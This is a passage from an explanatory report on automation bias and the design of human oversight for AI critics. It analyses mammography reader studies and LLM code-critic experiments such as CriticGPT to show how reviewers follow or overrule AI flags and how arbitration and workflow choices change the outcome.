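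Many published studies run the sessions with and without AI in a fixed order, which makes the effect of AI hard to separate from the effect of order. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, always ran the session without AI first. The session with AI came six weeks later, and average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, ran the AI session first. Their radiologists took about 5 seconds longer with AI on chest X-rays where it had marked the right spot. AI appeared to save time in one experiment and add time in the other, but in both, the radiologists were faster in the second session.

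Alternating the order doesn't help if engineers remember the answers. A bug that took half an hour to find is probably more memorable than one mammogram among hundreds, so a gap of six weeks may be too short for code. Each engineer can instead see each change only once, with the critic for some changes and without it for others. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, did this with 29 developers, who each reviewed up to three programs under three different conditions. This design needs more people because differences between reviewers no longer cancel out.

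The analysis has to allow for variation among both engineers and changes. Ten engineers who judge 14 changes produce 140 verdicts, but these are not 140 independent pieces of evidence. If the critic's effect varies between engineers with variance V₁ and between changes with variance V₂, and the remaining noise has variance V₃, then with R engineers and C changes

variance of the average effect = V₁/R + V₂/C + V₃/(R × C).

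If the standard deviations are 10, 30 and 50 percentage points, the standard error is 9.6 points, but an analysis that treated the 140 verdicts as independent would give 5. Recruiting 1,000 engineers would only reduce the standard error from 9.6 to 8 points, while using 56 changes instead of 14 would reduce it to 5.5. Treating verdicts as independent can therefore make a study with many engineers and few changes look more precise than it is.

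Cases often vary more than people do. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 people judged an AI's answers to 48 questions. On a log-odds scale, the questions' difficulty varied about three times as much as the participants' ability (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29).

### Separate results for each kind of case

Testers should report results separately for cases where the critic was right to object, wrong to object, right to stay silent and wrong to stay silent, because an overall average can hide the fact that an overseer is simply copying the critic.

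One example comes from an experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues, who used 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a nodule or mass that could be cancer. The researchers arranged the boxes marking suspicious spots to imitate an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and they told the three radiologists those figures. The table shows one radiologist's results, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

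| What the simulated AI did | X-rays | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the nodule | 96 | 79 | 95 |
| Missed the nodule and marked nothing | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the nodule and marked another spot | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Marked a healthy X-ray | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Marked nothing on a healthy X-ray | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| All | 180 | 133 | 146 |

With the AI, this radiologist improved from 74% to 81%, and both sensitivity and specificity rose. But copying the AI every time would have given 144 right answers, almost the same as the radiologist's 146. On the 36 X-rays where the AI was wrong, the radiologist was right 23 times without it and only 4 times with it. The other two radiologists resisted the AI's errors much better. On the 24 X-rays where it missed a nodule without marking anything or marked a healthy lung, one was right 19 times both with and without it, and the other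 17 times. Because individuals differ this much, the result of a study with one or two overseers could depend heavily on who they are.

Testers also need the unaided results to tell how often people follow an error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with doctors in specialist training, counted a doctor as showing automation bias if their answer matched the AI's deliberately wrong one. Some doctors might have made that mistake anyway, so testers should subtract the share who make it without the AI.

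Cases where the critic is wrongly silent are rare in real work. The critic in the running example is wrongly silent on 10 changes in 1,000, so a test with 14 such cases would need about 1,400 ordinary changes. Testers usually add extra flawed cases instead, but people judge differently when errors are common.

### The base rate changes how people judge

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues selected mammograms of 758 Swedish women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists read them with the usual double reading and discussion, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The researchers didn't tell the radiologists how many of the women had cancer. The table compares their decisions with those of the original screeners, who had seen the same images among thousands of mostly healthy ones. d' (ability to tell women with cancer from those without) and c (caution) are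 calculated here from the published counts.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.43 | 0.93 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.33 | −0.22 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.75 | 0.20 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 2.25 | 0.63 |

Without AI, the study radiologists caught 75 more cancers than the original screeners but would have called back 124 healthy women instead of 6. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers there were and became more suspicious without meaning to.

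That would be a sensible reaction. If b is the base rate, the best criterion for a judge is

c = ln[((1 − b)/b) × (cost of an overcall / cost of a miss)] / d'.

For a judge with a d' of 2, raising the base rate from 1% to 50% lowers the best c by 2.3. The radiologists' c was about 1.15 lower than the original screeners'. The same effect works in the other direction. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, warns that misses rise as disease becomes rarer. He says about 0.4% of women screened in North America have cancer.

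Something besides the base rate probably contributed, because d' also differed, and a change in suspicion alone should leave d' roughly unchanged. The original screeners were different people, and they had information that the study radiologists lacked, including any symptoms and earlier biopsies. The scoring also favored them, because calling a woman back could lead to the diagnosis that proved them right. Some cancers are nearly invisible, which makes d' look higher at stricter thresholds. Calling back a healthy woman in an experiment also has no consequences, so radiologists might call back more women there even at a normal base rate.

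The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, and the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity moved towards the AI's when they used it. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and caught 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23, but they spared 71 healthy women a call-back. Individual readers dropped a suspicion 168 times, including 57 times when the woman had cancer, and added one only 6 times. The fixed order of the sessions may have affected all of these results, and three radiologists are too few to show how much others would differ.

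A software team that tests its critic on a set in which half the code changes are flawed should expect the same distortion. Its engineers will probably catch more errors and reject more sound changes than they would at work. Comparing their results with and without the critic is more reliable than either set of rates alone, but it can still mislead. If the test has made the engineers too suspicious, a cautious critic will seem to reduce mistaken rejections.

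### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested how radiologists respond to wrong ratings that they believe come from an AI. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The first 10 ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

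| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap is very large, but it doesn't measure how much harm the suggestions did. *Diagnostic Imaging* notes that the study had no condition without AI, so we can't tell how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, far more often than those of systems in clinical use (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*).

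Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, did include unaided reading. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again with AI six weeks later. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was often wrong. It correctly marked 26 cancers, missed 14, wrongly flagged 14 healthy women and correctly marked nothing in the other 6 cases.

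On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from 10 cancers to 5 or 6. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a p-value of 0.002. That is about the lowest the researchers' test can produce with ten readers, which suggests that all ten found fewer cancers. But the test treats the 14 cancers as fixed, so it doesn't show that the drop would be as large for other cancers.

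On the 14 false alarms, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI. This is hard to explain if they were simply following the AI, because following a false alarm means calling back a healthy woman. In both groups, the readers called back fewer women in the second session. The AI may have reassured them, or something else may have made them less suspicious the second time. Results on the 26 cancers that the AI marked could help separate these explanations, because a general loss of suspicion would lower detection there too.

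Eye-tracking gives some support to the idea that readers made less effort because the AI flagged nothing. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with AI and 0.47 without. This small difference is unlikely to account for the whole drop in sensitivity.

Dratsch's radiologists followed false suggestions of a higher rating, while Taib's called back fewer women when the AI raised a false alarm. Experience explains part of the difference. On Dratsch's measure of bias, such suggestions influenced inexperienced readers more than three times as much as very experienced ones (4.0 against 1.2). A study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found the same pattern. When the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings,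 compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

The suggestions also differed, because Dratsch's radiologists saw a finished conclusion, while Taib's saw a mark and a suspicion score for any spot that the AI scored at least 10 out of 100. One healthy woman's mammogram had marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to call her back when they read without AI, but only two did with it. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used a product from the same company, Lunit, and counted scores below 40 as negative. The woman's marks were technically false alarms, but a reader who was already suspicious of a spot could reasonably have found a score of 35 reassuring.

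Finally, Taib's readers had little room to get worse, because without AI they had already wanted to call back 79% of the healthy women in this group. The study's researchers suggest that developers should focus on reducing omissions, because readers can dismiss false alarms. Hall (2026) draws a similar lesson in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. The evidence supports this advice for experienced readers with scored marks, but not for beginners or for critics that state a conclusion. False alarms also take time. The median reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

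Despite the large drop on missed cancers, the AI may not do harm overall. If a critic reports 80% of errors, a loss of 32 points on the other 20% lowers overall sensitivity by 6.4 points, and a gain of 8 points on the reported errors offsets this. Testers should weight the result for each kind of case by how often it occurs in real work. HealthDay (2025) reports a study in which 12 radiologists from 10 institutions were more accurate overall with AI support.

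### Critics built on language models

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared code reviews by people alone, a critic alone and both together. The critic was OpenAI's CriticGPT, now an old model. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python spent about 50 minutes on each review of code that ChatGPT had written. In the combined condition, their review form already contained CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. Other contractors then rated the reviews without knowing who had written them.

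The combined reviews covered the serious problems better than reviews by people alone, but no better than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than those by people alone. The contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments and seldom added new ones. The experiment measured the quality of the reviews, not whether anyone made a better decision about the code.

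In a second test, CriticGPT examined ChatGPT answers that a human had already rated as flawless. When it objected to an answer, reviewers who saw the objection found a serious problem 24% of the time. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critic, they found one only 6% of the time. Better reviewing is only one possible cause of the difference. CriticGPT also picked out the suspicious answers, and its objections may have persuaded some reviewers that problems were serious when they weren't. Having people review the same answers without the objections would have helped separate these effects.

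The developers in Tufano's study, who reviewed small programs with planted problems, also built on the reviews they were given. When they started from a review by GPT-4, they kept 89% of the issues it had raised and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. They found more problems than when reviewing alone, but the extra ones were minor. In the third condition, the same developers received a review that listed every planted problem and was presented as written by an AI. Even this review saved them no time, because they still had to check each comment.

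Recchia and colleagues tested people who know less than the AI they are checking. In their first experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, then discussed them with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model's answers were right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting them. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both options. They did better than the other half when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

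In the second experiment, the 106 participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Their final accuracy was 74%, or 73% if the model also suggested what to look up. On average, the research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, including in a group that earned $15 for each correct answer. The researchers suspect confirmation bias, in which people give more weight to evidence that agrees with what they already believe. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 participants.

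Doctors have had a similar problem. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In another trial, 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, but those who received advice with planted errors in half of the cases still reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had it.

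Newer experiments suggest that people benefit more when they can check the AI's claims quickly. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for California courts, which must check that a debt collector has met certain legal requirements before ruling against someone who hasn't responded. The assistant flags requirements that the filing doesn't seem to meet and highlights the relevant passages. In an experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest for requirements that required a lot of document searching, where errors fell by up to 62%. A highlighted passage takes seconds to check, while Recchia's participants could spend 20 minutes on a claim and still not know whether it was true. Court staff average about four minutes per case, though,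 and may check less carefully than the students.

Seeing the AI's answer may be partly why people accept its mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions on which the AI had low confidence. Those who saw its top two answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. People who worked on smaller parts of the problem without seeing the AI's answer didn't show the same pattern. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check facts. One raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's own judgement was right and did no harm where it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). The researchers think the search results and evidence may have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

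Even when people notice an AI's mistake, they may not act on it. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI that rates teaching videos and asked experts to check it. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct output. But they changed their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%). A reader study should therefore record the overseer's final decision as well as whether they agree with the critic.

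### How good could the team be?

To judge whether an overseer makes good use of a critic, the testers need to know how well the two could do together. Suppose that each of them gets some amount of evidence about every code change, as in signal detection theory, and that their errors are independent. The best strategy is to add the two amounts, with each weighted by its owner's d'. The distance between the centres of the flawed and sound bell curves is then d'human² + d'critic², and the standard deviation is the square root of that sum. Dividing one by the other gives

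d'team = √(d'human² + d'critic²).

An engineer with a d' of 1.5 and a critic with a d' of 2.0 could therefore reach 2.5 together.

If their errors have a correlation of r, meaning that they tend to find the same sound changes suspicious and the same flawed ones harmless, the formula becomes

d'team = √[(d'human² + d'critic² − 2r × d'human × d'critic) / (1 − r²)].

| | d' | Errors caught with false alarms on 10% of sound changes |
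|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 1.5 | 59% |
| Critic alone | 2.0 | 76% |
| Ideal team, independent errors | 2.5 | 89% |
| Ideal team, error correlation of 0.5 | 2.08 | 79% |

If the engineer's and critic's errors have a correlation of 0.5, most of the gain over the critic alone disappears. The whole gain disappears at 0.75, the ratio of the engineer's d' to the critic's, because the engineer's evidence then adds nothing to the critic's. The benchmark also assumes that the engineer sees how strong the critic's evidence is. If the critic only objects or stays silent, with equal error rates on flawed and sound changes, the best possible d' with independent errors falls from 2.5 to about 2.27.

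The same calculation changes the interpretation of Recchia's results. For two-choice questions, z(accuracy) can replace d'. In the first experiment, people were right 55% of the time and the model 75%. An ideal combination of independent judgements would have been right only 75.4% of the time, so the participants could do little better than defer to the model. In the second, people who researched without AI were right 73% of the time, and the model was again right 75% of the time. Combining those judgements ideally would give 82% if their errors were independent and 77% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. Participants who saw the model's answer before their research got 74%. The comparison is rough, because only ten people worked without AI, but it suggests that those who saw the model's answer first did not benefit from knowledge they could have found on their own.

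A team can estimate the correlation by having engineers and the critic score the same changes separately. It should calculate the correlation once for flawed changes and once for sound ones. Both sets of scores tend to be higher for flawed work, and that alone will make them correlate across the whole set. Taib's results are a reason to expect some overlap. Without AI, the readers wanted to call back 79% of the healthy women for whom the AI had raised a false alarm, though the researchers had picked these cases deliberately. The same readers found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, so they had evidence that the AI lacked, but they lost much of that advantage when they read the images with its help.

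## Choosing when the critic speaks and who settles disagreements

A team can protect the overseer's independent judgement by having the overseer decide before seeing the critic's report, or by having the two judge each item separately and asking another person to settle their disagreements. It can also use the critic to decide how much human attention each item gets. Each arrangement corrects some errors and makes others more likely.

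The rule for combining two opinions can matter as much as the quality of the opinions. Suppose an engineer reviews the 1,000 code changes from the earlier example without seeing the critic's comments, and that the engineer's errors are independent of the critic's. The engineer catches 60% of the 50 errors and wrongly objects to 4% of the 950 sound changes. In the last row of the table, an arbiter reviews the 147 changes on which the two disagree, and recognises 70% of the real errors and 90% of the sound changes among them.

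| Rule | Errors caught (of 50) | Overcalls (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the engineer | 30 | 38 |
| Follow the critic | 40 | 95 |
| Act if either objects | 46 | 129 |
| Act only if both object | 24 | 4 |
| Arbiter settles disagreements | 39 | 16 |

Arbitration can't catch the four errors that both the engineer and the critic missed. It can only reduce overcalls, at the risk of dismissing some of the other 46 errors. Catching more errors with a critic therefore helps only if the arbiter recognises them as errors.

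### Two human readers

Any arrangement with a critic should be compared with adding a second human reviewer. In the Dutch screening data from Coolen and colleagues, the first reader called back 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader, who couldn't see the first reader's verdict, added the 82 cancers and 530 false alarms described earlier, which increased the cancers found by 13% and the false alarms by 23%.

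The second reader helped less than independent errors would predict. First readers found 71% of the 866 cancers that came to light within about two years, and second readers found 33% of the 250 that first readers did not flag. If second readers were as good as first readers and their errors were independent, they would have found about 71% of those 250 as well. Part of the gap is unavoidable because some cancers don't show on the image. Coolen and colleagues also warn that a radiologist might read differently without a colleague as a safety net, so the first reader's results don't show how well one person would do alone.

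### Showing the critic's report from the start

The overseer can see the critic's objections during the first reading, as when an engineer opens a pull request and finds the critic's comments already there. The objections can draw attention to problems the overseer would otherwise miss, and a lack of objections can correct unfounded suspicions. The overseer also needs to read the item only once. But this arrangement encourages automation bias, and it leaves nobody with an independent opinion to compare with the critic's.

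Screening provides little evidence about the net effect. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million examinations, but only two displayed the AI's marks during the normal reading. Together, those two suggested that 31% more cancers were found, with a 95% interval from 10% fewer to 91% more. Both compared results before and after a clinic introduced the AI, so other changes over the same period could have contributed.

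### Showing it after the overseer has decided

A critic can also wait for the overseer's verdict before objecting. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied software used at 12 German screening sites. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without the AI's marks. If the radiologist calls it normal but the AI rates it highly suspicious, an alert shows the suspected location, and the radiologist has to accept or reject the alert. This can correct a missed cancer but not a false alarm, because no alert appears when only the radiologist is suspicious.

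Among 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read with the software, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 call-backs and 204 cancer diagnoses. Some of those cancers would have been found anyway, because a second radiologist also read each mammogram. The sites found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, with similar call-back rates. These rates are adjusted for differences between the groups, but the study wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, and they used it more often for mammograms that the AI classified as normal.

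Under this arrangement, people may defend the verdict they have just given. The radiologists rejected about half of the alerts, and the study can't show how many of those rejections were mistakes. Overseers may also become less careful if they expect an alert to catch whatever they miss.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, waited even longer. In a Scottish programme, two people read each mammogram and settled any disagreement before anyone saw the AI's result. If the AI had flagged a woman whom they had decided not to call back, two or three people looked again. This happened for 1,345 of 10,889 women. The reviewers called back 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 from routine reading. Human arbiters had already examined and cleared four of those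 11 women, so the flag led people to reverse a considered decision and not just to notice something they had overlooked.

Only 0.8% of these late flags led to a cancer diagnosis, no higher than the cancer rate among all the women in the study (1.1%). The rate was low because the human readers had already found most of the cancers the AI could detect, so the remaining flags were mostly false alarms.

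A critic's confidence therefore has to be calibrated for its place in the workflow as well as for the type of work. In the running example, 30% of the critic's objections are right when it reviews all 1,000 changes. If it reviews only the changes the engineer has passed, it sees 20 flawed ones and 912 sound ones. It objects to 16 of the flawed changes and 91 of the sound ones, so only 15% of its objections are right. A stated confidence of 30% would be accurate in the first arrangement but double the correct figure in the second.

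### The critic as an independent reader

A critic and a human judge every item without seeing each other's verdicts, and arbiters settle the disagreements. This arrangement can correct misses and false alarms by either one. It also requires a lot of arbitration, and the result depends on how the arbiters treat the critic.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested adding an AI to the two radiologists who read each mammogram in a German programme. The radiologists didn't see the AI's results until the consensus meeting, where two readers and a programme director decided whom to call back. Among 15,356 women, double reading alone would have found 105 cancers, and adding the AI found 10 more (9.5%). Cases sent to the meeting rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and call-backs from 689 to 838.

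The human readers were still necessary. The AI missed 13 cancers that they found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that usually grows slowly, so some of them might never have harmed the patient. The study had no long-term follow-up to settle this.

The table compares what each additional check contributed. "False call-backs per cancer" is the number of healthy women called back for each cancer found.

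| Additional check | Call-backs | Cancers among them | False call-backs per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human reader (Coolen) | 612 | 82 | 6.5 |
| AI as third reader (Lehnen) | 149 | 10 | 13.9 |
| AI after double reading (de Vries) | 55 | 11 | 4.0 |
| Alert after a "normal" verdict (Eisemann) | 541 | 204 | 1.7 |

The last row looks better than it should, because it includes cancers that the other radiologist might have caught. The two middle rows are easier to compare, since both studies added an AI to two human readers. In each study, about 1% of the women flagged only by the AI were found to have cancer. But Lehnen's arbiters called back 17% of those women, while de Vries's called back 4%. Much of the difference in false call-backs therefore came from how the arbiters handled the flags.

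### Arbiters and the source of a flag

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial shows most clearly how arbiters treat flags from different sources. Two radiologists and an AI each examined mammograms from about 55,000 women, and every woman flagged by at least one of them went to a consensus discussion. Karin Dembrower and colleagues published an analysis of those discussions in 2025. The first two columns of figures come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the last column is their product.

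| Flagged by | Called back | Cancer among those called back | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The arbiters called back women flagged by one radiologist three times as often as women flagged only by the AI. Yet among the women they called back, cancer was over six times as common in those flagged only by the AI, at 22%. That rate can't be applied to the AI flags they dismissed, because the arbiters had called back the women who seemed most suspicious. Out of every 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, they called back 46, and about 10 of them had cancer. The other 954 had no further tests, so at least 1% of all these flags were right, but nobody knows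 how much higher the true share is.

The figures suggest that the arbiters demanded stronger evidence when a flag came from the AI, but they don't prove it. The same percentages could arise if the arbiters called back every woman who seemed to have at least a 2% chance of cancer, whoever flagged her. This would happen if 46 of 1,000 AI flags looked 22% likely to be cancer, 142 of 1,000 radiologist flags looked 3.4% likely, and the rest of both looked less than 2% likely. Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may have picked up signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. They plan to count the cancers that appear before the next screening, which should show whether the arbiters wrongly dismissed more of the AI's flags.

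The arbiters may also have given too little weight to the absence of an AI flag. When both radiologists flagged a woman and the AI did not, the arbiters called her back 57% of the time, but only 2.5% of those women had cancer, compared with 34.2% when the AI also flagged them.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the source of an opinion matters. The study used mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI or one of five radiologists marked suspicious spots, and then one of four other radiologists saw the marks and made the final decision, without separate arbitration. The researchers randomly assigned the type of first reader and whether the second reader knew who had made the marks. All marks looked the same. The table counts each breast separately.

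| First reader | Sensitivity alone | Specificity alone | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 84.5% | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| AI | 83.6% | 71.5% | 85.2% | 79.5% |

The AI alone was right about 74.0% of breasts, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. (The paper's abstract gives the AI's accuracy as 80.8%, but the results section shows that this figure is for the final decisions after an AI first reading.) The second reader mainly added missed cancers when the first reader was human, but mainly removed false alarms and added few cancers when the first reader was the AI. The AI's extra false alarms may have distracted the second reader from finding the cancers it missed.

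When first readings were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. The second readers therefore corrected the AI's errors more readily than human errors. This may be because the AI's errors were easier to recognise, and not necessarily because the second readers distrusted machines, since in half of the readings they didn't know whether a human or the AI had made the marks. They corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses.

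Telling second readers whether a human or the AI had made the marks raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. These percentages appear to be shares of all readings, not of the first reader's errors, because 60 and 84 corrections, each out of 440 readings, reproduce the published test result. The percentages also combine human and AI first readers, so they don't show that people became more critical of the AI in particular. The second readers wrongly dismissed 13 correct AI marks and no correct human ones. They knew the source in seven of those 13 cases and didn't in the other six, so hiding it would probably not have prevented the dismissals.

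### What arbitration cost in the NHS study

Simulations that replace one reader with an AI rely on assumptions about what arbiters would do, and these can greatly affect the results. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with Google's AI and found a 17.7% increase in cancer detection. When Warren and colleagues had real people arbitrate with the same version of the AI, the detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 women, compared with 7.6 for two human readers. Differences between the women in the two studies are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the AI's large advantage in Warren's study nearly disappeared after arbitration.

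The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, and the original screening had not found the cancer in 80 of them. The wrong locations described earlier explain only 36 of the 84 cases with a known location. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbiters still overruled it. In 20 more, it had marked both the cancer and at least one harmless spot. The remaining four women each had more than one cancer, of which the AI had located only one.

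Arbiters made those 93 errors while correctly overruling the AI on 2,307 healthy women, so 96% of their decisions to overrule it were right. If they had called back all 2,400 women, they would have sent about 25 healthy women for tests for each additional cancer found, compared with about four per cancer among the women they did call back. Simply telling arbiters to trust the AI more would have led to many unnecessary tests, so they needed a way to recognize when the AI was right.

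The extra arbitration depended on each centre's existing rule:

| | Two human readers | Human and AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1, arbitrates disagreements | 891 | 2,158 | 142% |
| Centre 2, arbitrates every call-back | 2,558 | 3,125 | 22% |

Centre 2 had a smaller increase because it was already arbitrating nearly three times as many cases. The AI still saved time overall, since it halved the number of initial human readings. Warren and colleagues put the saving in reading time at 36% for Centre 1 and 44% for Centre 2, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. They appear to have divided the time saved by the time for initial readings only. If that time also includes the arbitrations the centres were already doing, the savings are about 33% and 34%. Accounting for the 9% of women whose images the AI couldn't process would reduce the savings a little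 further.

A software team could face a similar shift in work. In the opening example, the arbiter must settle 147 disagreements, and each may take longer than an ordinary review because someone has already found the change acceptable.

### Sorting work by suspicion

A critic can also determine how many people examine each item. Sorting items this way can free people to spend more time on suspicious work, though it doesn't correct any errors. But the flaws the critic misses can then end up in the pile that gets the least human attention. In the running example, the critic leaves 865 changes without comment, 10 of them flawed. Four of those errors get through if the engineer reads the changes, and all 10 do if nobody reads them. Skipping these changes would save the team 865 reviews and about 34 overcalls but add six misses.

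The German software in Eisemann's study also labelled over half of the mammograms as normal before radiologists read them. Of the 154,891 women with this label, radiologists and consensus meetings still called back 1,905, and 20 of those (1%) had cancer. In a simulation where nobody read the images labelled normal, the sites that used the software would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, with 15% fewer call-backs. But the study counted only cancers found by screening, so it doesn't measure how many women labelled normal had cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on images with the label and 67 seconds on the others. That may be because the images were easier, because the label made the radiologists less careful, or both.

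A more cautious option is to skip the second human reading only when the AI agrees with the first reader that nothing is wrong. In a simulation by de Vries and colleagues, this reduced the reading workload by 37% without missing any of the 106 cancers that routine screening had found. The simulation assumes that the first reader would be just as careful without a human colleague reading after them, an assumption that Coolen and colleagues questioned.

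The best evidence for any of these arrangements comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also see marks on suspicious spots, but only after reading the images without them. The researchers told them to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the AI's finding was obviously false.

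*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The AI group had only seven more false call-backs (772 against 765) and needed 44.2% fewer readings. This is a much better trade-off than the other studies found from adding a second human reader or a third AI reader.

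The trial can't show which part of the procedure produced the benefit. Sorting could have helped by directing a second reader to the riskiest tenth of the examinations. The marks could have helped by showing radiologists what they had missed. The visible score and the instruction about the top 1% could also have changed how readily they called women back. A team that copied only the sorting, or only the marks, would have no grounds to expect the same result. For a similar reason, the meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* treats the individual trials as its main result and the pooled figure as secondary, noting that MASAI tested AI-based sorting while ScreenTrustCAD replaced one of two radiologists.

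The two-year results also make the higher number of cancers found harder to interpret. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, with a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the two years after screening (about 82, compared with 93 in the control group), a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the additional cancers would probably have appeared later than that, or never. Finding a slow-growing cancer early may still save a life, but the trial hasn't yet shown how often it does. A code critic can likewise raise its sensitivity by finding real faults that would not have caused trouble for years.

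### What arbiters of a code critic would need to see

These studies all concern mammograms, and a language-model critic gives arbiters much more to read than a box on an image. Still, the reasons arbiters wrongly dismissed correct flags suggest what arbiters would need when reviewing such a critic's objections.

Arbiters first need a claim they can check. In Warren's study, the arbiters saw boxes without scores or explanations, and many were in the wrong place. A code critic should identify the line, the input that triggers the fault, and what the program would do wrong. Ideally, it should supply a failing test, which an arbiter can run without having to decide whether the critic's prose is convincing.

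Each objection also needs its own ruling. Cases in which Warren's arbiters wrongly overruled the AI averaged 1.27 false boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. The researchers suspect the extra boxes distracted the arbiters from the correct ones. If a critic posts one serious objection among four trivial ones and the arbiter has to accept or reject the whole review, the serious one could be lost in the same way.

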